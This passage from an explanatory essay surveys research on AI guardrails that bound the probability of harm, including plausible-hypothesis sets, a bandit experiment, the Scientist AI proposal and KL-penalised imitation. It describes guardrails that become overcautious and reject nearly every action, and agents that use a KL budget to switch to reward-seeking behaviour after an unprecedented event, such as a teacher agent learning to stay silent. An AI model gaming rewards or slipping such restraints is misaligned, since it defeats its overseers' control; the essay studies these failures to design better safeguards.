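The first inequality holds because w* is at least w, and the second holds because the selected hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by w* shows that h is at least h*. The proposition guarantees that this happens after finitely many observations but does not give the number.

When an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, as they usually do, the true hypothesis may never have the highest weight. However, with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. This gives a weak bound on h*. With the same probability, h* is at most the largest product of any hypothesis's weight and harm probability, divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight.

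A stronger bound uses a set of plausible hypotheses. We rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true hypothesis at all times. The highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

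Suppose four hypotheses about a machine each started with a weight of 25%, and the record has changed their weights as follows.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of running total | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 20% | 1.8% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The mixture's forecast is the sum of the last column, about 3%. The rule for independent data selects C and gives a bound of 20%. For dependent data and δ = 5%, α must be below 1.25%. With α = 1.2% the set contains A, B and C, so the bound is again 20%. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, α must be below 0.25%, which adds D to the set and raises the bound to 90%. The weak bound for δ = 5% is 1.8%/1.25%, or 144%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%.

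If D is true, 20% is too low. For independent data, this would mean that the record is still too short. For dependent data, it would mean that the record is misleading to a degree that has at most a 5% chance of occurring. Later data may never correct the effect of such a record. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the first observation a 1% chance, its only rival gives it 100%, and they agree about everything afterwards. If they start with equal weights and the observation occurs, the true hypothesis's weight falls to about 1% and stays there.

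The bound for dependent data also holds when hypotheses agree on every observation and disagree only about harm. For example, a low enough α keeps "the machine is safe only in calm weather" in the set, however many calm-weather tests the machine passes. Bengio and colleagues apply this to sensor tampering, with one hypothesis that counts harm that occurs and another that counts harm the sensor records. The two agree until the sensor first fails, so the guardrail could still reject the first attempt to disable the sensor, provided the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

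### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options with random rewards. The average reward of each option depends on its known features and on an unknown string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at first. Each episode lasts up to 25 choices, but ends early with an explosion if a reward exceeds a certain limit.

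Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with a small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, they rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the mixture's forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the experiment violates, was about as cautious as a guardrail with a small α.

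For comparison, one guardrail was given the true hypothesis. It prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold was low but allowed many at a threshold of 10%. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%, so limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk.

With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, α must be below 1 in 20,480 for 95% confidence. At larger values of α, the highest harm probability in the set still exceeded the true probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

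### When the true hypothesis is missing or has little weight

The bounds can fail if the class leaves out the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a class with only two hypotheses, say a 60% and a 40% chance of heads. The weight on each hypothesis comes close to 100% infinitely often. If heads means harm, the rule for independent data gives a bound of 40% whenever the 40% hypothesis has more than 60% of the weight, although the true chance of harm is 50%.

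More often, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest expected log loss. These can still assign far too low a probability to a rare harm, because rare events contribute little to that loss.

Any decidable class leaves out some computable hypotheses, so a runnable guardrail may lack the true one. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also requires the class to contain μ_E. If all the world models are finite-state, the theorem covers only events that a finite-state machine can recognise, and only if the world is finite-state too. Adding a catch-all hypothesis does not help, because it gives no harm probability. Only a harm probability of 100% is certain to keep the bound valid, and the guardrail then rejects every action while the catch-all stays in the set.

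A larger class is more likely to contain the truth but leaves less weight for each hypothesis. Suppose the weights follow the universal prior and the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁷. After 1,000 safe days, one hypothesis may have nearly all the weight. A variant could agree with it about every past day but predict that a particular action will cause a disaster on day 1,001. If this exception takes 40 bits to describe, the variant has about 2⁻⁴⁰ of the weight, which is above α, so it is in the set and the guardrail rejects the action. Similar exceptions exist for every action that is easy to describe, including doing nothing.

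Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as the first of their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Suppose a long supervised period gives the true hypothesis half the weight. If we treat the weights at that point as a new prior, α need only be below 0.5% for 99% confidence, and the 40-bit exceptions are excluded. But if the machine has a fault that first appears on day 1,001, one of those exceptions is the true hypothesis, and the supervised record contains no sign of the fault.

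### When the posterior is approximate

Calculating the exact posterior is usually infeasible, and for the universal class it is impossible. Suppose a program estimates each hypothesis's posterior weight to within a factor of ten. The bound for independent data still holds eventually, but the true hypothesis may first need 100 times the weight of every rival. For dependent data, we can preserve the guarantee by dividing α by ten. In the example with four hypotheses and 95% confidence, the smaller α admits hypothesis D and raises the bound from 20% to 90%.

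No choice of α helps if the approximation misses the true hypothesis. This is a particular problem for Cohen and Hutter's agent, whose protection can depend on a model with a weight of 1 in a billion. A program that draws a million models from the posterior has only a 0.1% chance of including that model. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

### The Scientist AI programme

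A neural network can be trained to approximate a posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action leads to harm. Probabilities conditional on a scenario with zero probability are undefined, so the guardrail can also reject questions about scenarios to which it assigns a probability near zero. This is cautious, but it leaves people without a forecast for situations they had thought impossible.

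*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies the central component, a network that estimates posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "a source claimed X" from "X", so that the network learns to estimate whether claims are true instead of repeating them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

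The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold compared with abstaining. A threshold of ln 10 allows an answer that raises the risk from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100,000. These forecasts average over the posterior instead of using the worst plausible hypothesis, so the estimate in the example with four hypotheses would be 3%. Bengio and colleagues suggest safety margins and abstention to allow for errors in the approximation.

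Their main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a network that underestimates harm in a coordinated way:

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

Suppose we group randomly initialised networks by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the factor by which training can increase such a fraction. If R is 1 in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that the trained network is dangerous is at most 1 in a million. Confidence in such a low bound depends on two arguments from Bengio and colleagues, that R is small because serious harm would require many consistent underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

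The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, not by the true probabilities. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The guardrail could therefore miss a danger that the data give no reason to expect. The paper still assumes that the class contains a correct model of the world. It defends this assumption by allowing models in natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which makes the posterior harder to compute.

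*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models already give consistent probabilities without such training. In one test, Potash asked the models for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probability that its source was careful and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. The direct answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by the probability of each case. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most consistent models. Four of the seven models had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small.

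Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the correct ones by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times as much as they differed from the model's own weighted averages. Within every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat an inconsistency as a warning. But Potash used only questions whose correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, so the test provides no evidence about rare harms.

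### Imitation after an unprecedented event

Another way to restrain an agent is to keep it close to human behaviour. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates human text. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the agent and the base model assign to what the agent does. If the base model gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of about 10 bits from the base model.

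In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this restraint can be weak when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, meaning a mixture of hypotheses about how trusted people act. Their argument uses hypotheses like μ_E, but with the opposite effect. For every hypothesis in the mixture, there is another that agrees with it until an event E first happens and then switches to maximizing reward. If the switch takes Δ bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and observations cannot reduce that ratio until E happens.

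Just after E, the agent can therefore switch to the reward-seeking policy by using about Δ bits of its budget once. With Δ = 30, random sampling from the imitator might produce this switch only once in a billion times, but an agent with a budget of 30 bits can make it with certainty, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. Rewards are imperfect measures of what designers want, so a policy that earns nearly the maximum may do so by harmful means.

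Δ depends on how complex the event and the reward are, and on a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for the history, but not directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest remaining unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it.

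To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B served as the base model and also generated the student's lines. The agents received more reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive, and their KL budget for a whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits). They learned to favour saying nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their KL budget early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used little more.

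A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always choose behaviour that the base model produces in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that many real conversations. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's transcript over the agent's in 85% of comparisons for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger one.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent penalised for departing from an imitator incurs little penalty for simple behaviour, even when people rarely behave that way. It did not compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models and training were too weak to validate the theorem directly.

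Their remedy is an imitator that keeps the same kind of α-set, but of hypotheses about the trusted people, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action that the people would never take has probability zero, so no policy within a finite KL budget can take it. Where the hypotheses disagree, the action probabilities sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with probability equal to the remainder.

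*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, shows that events that are extremely unlikely when the human acts remain unlikely when this imitator acts. Its requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But hypotheses that have agreed so far can disagree about an unprecedented event, so the imitator may need help at that moment, and a human has to be available and know what to do. Nobody has yet found a tractable approximation to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think that an ensemble of models may be progress towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.
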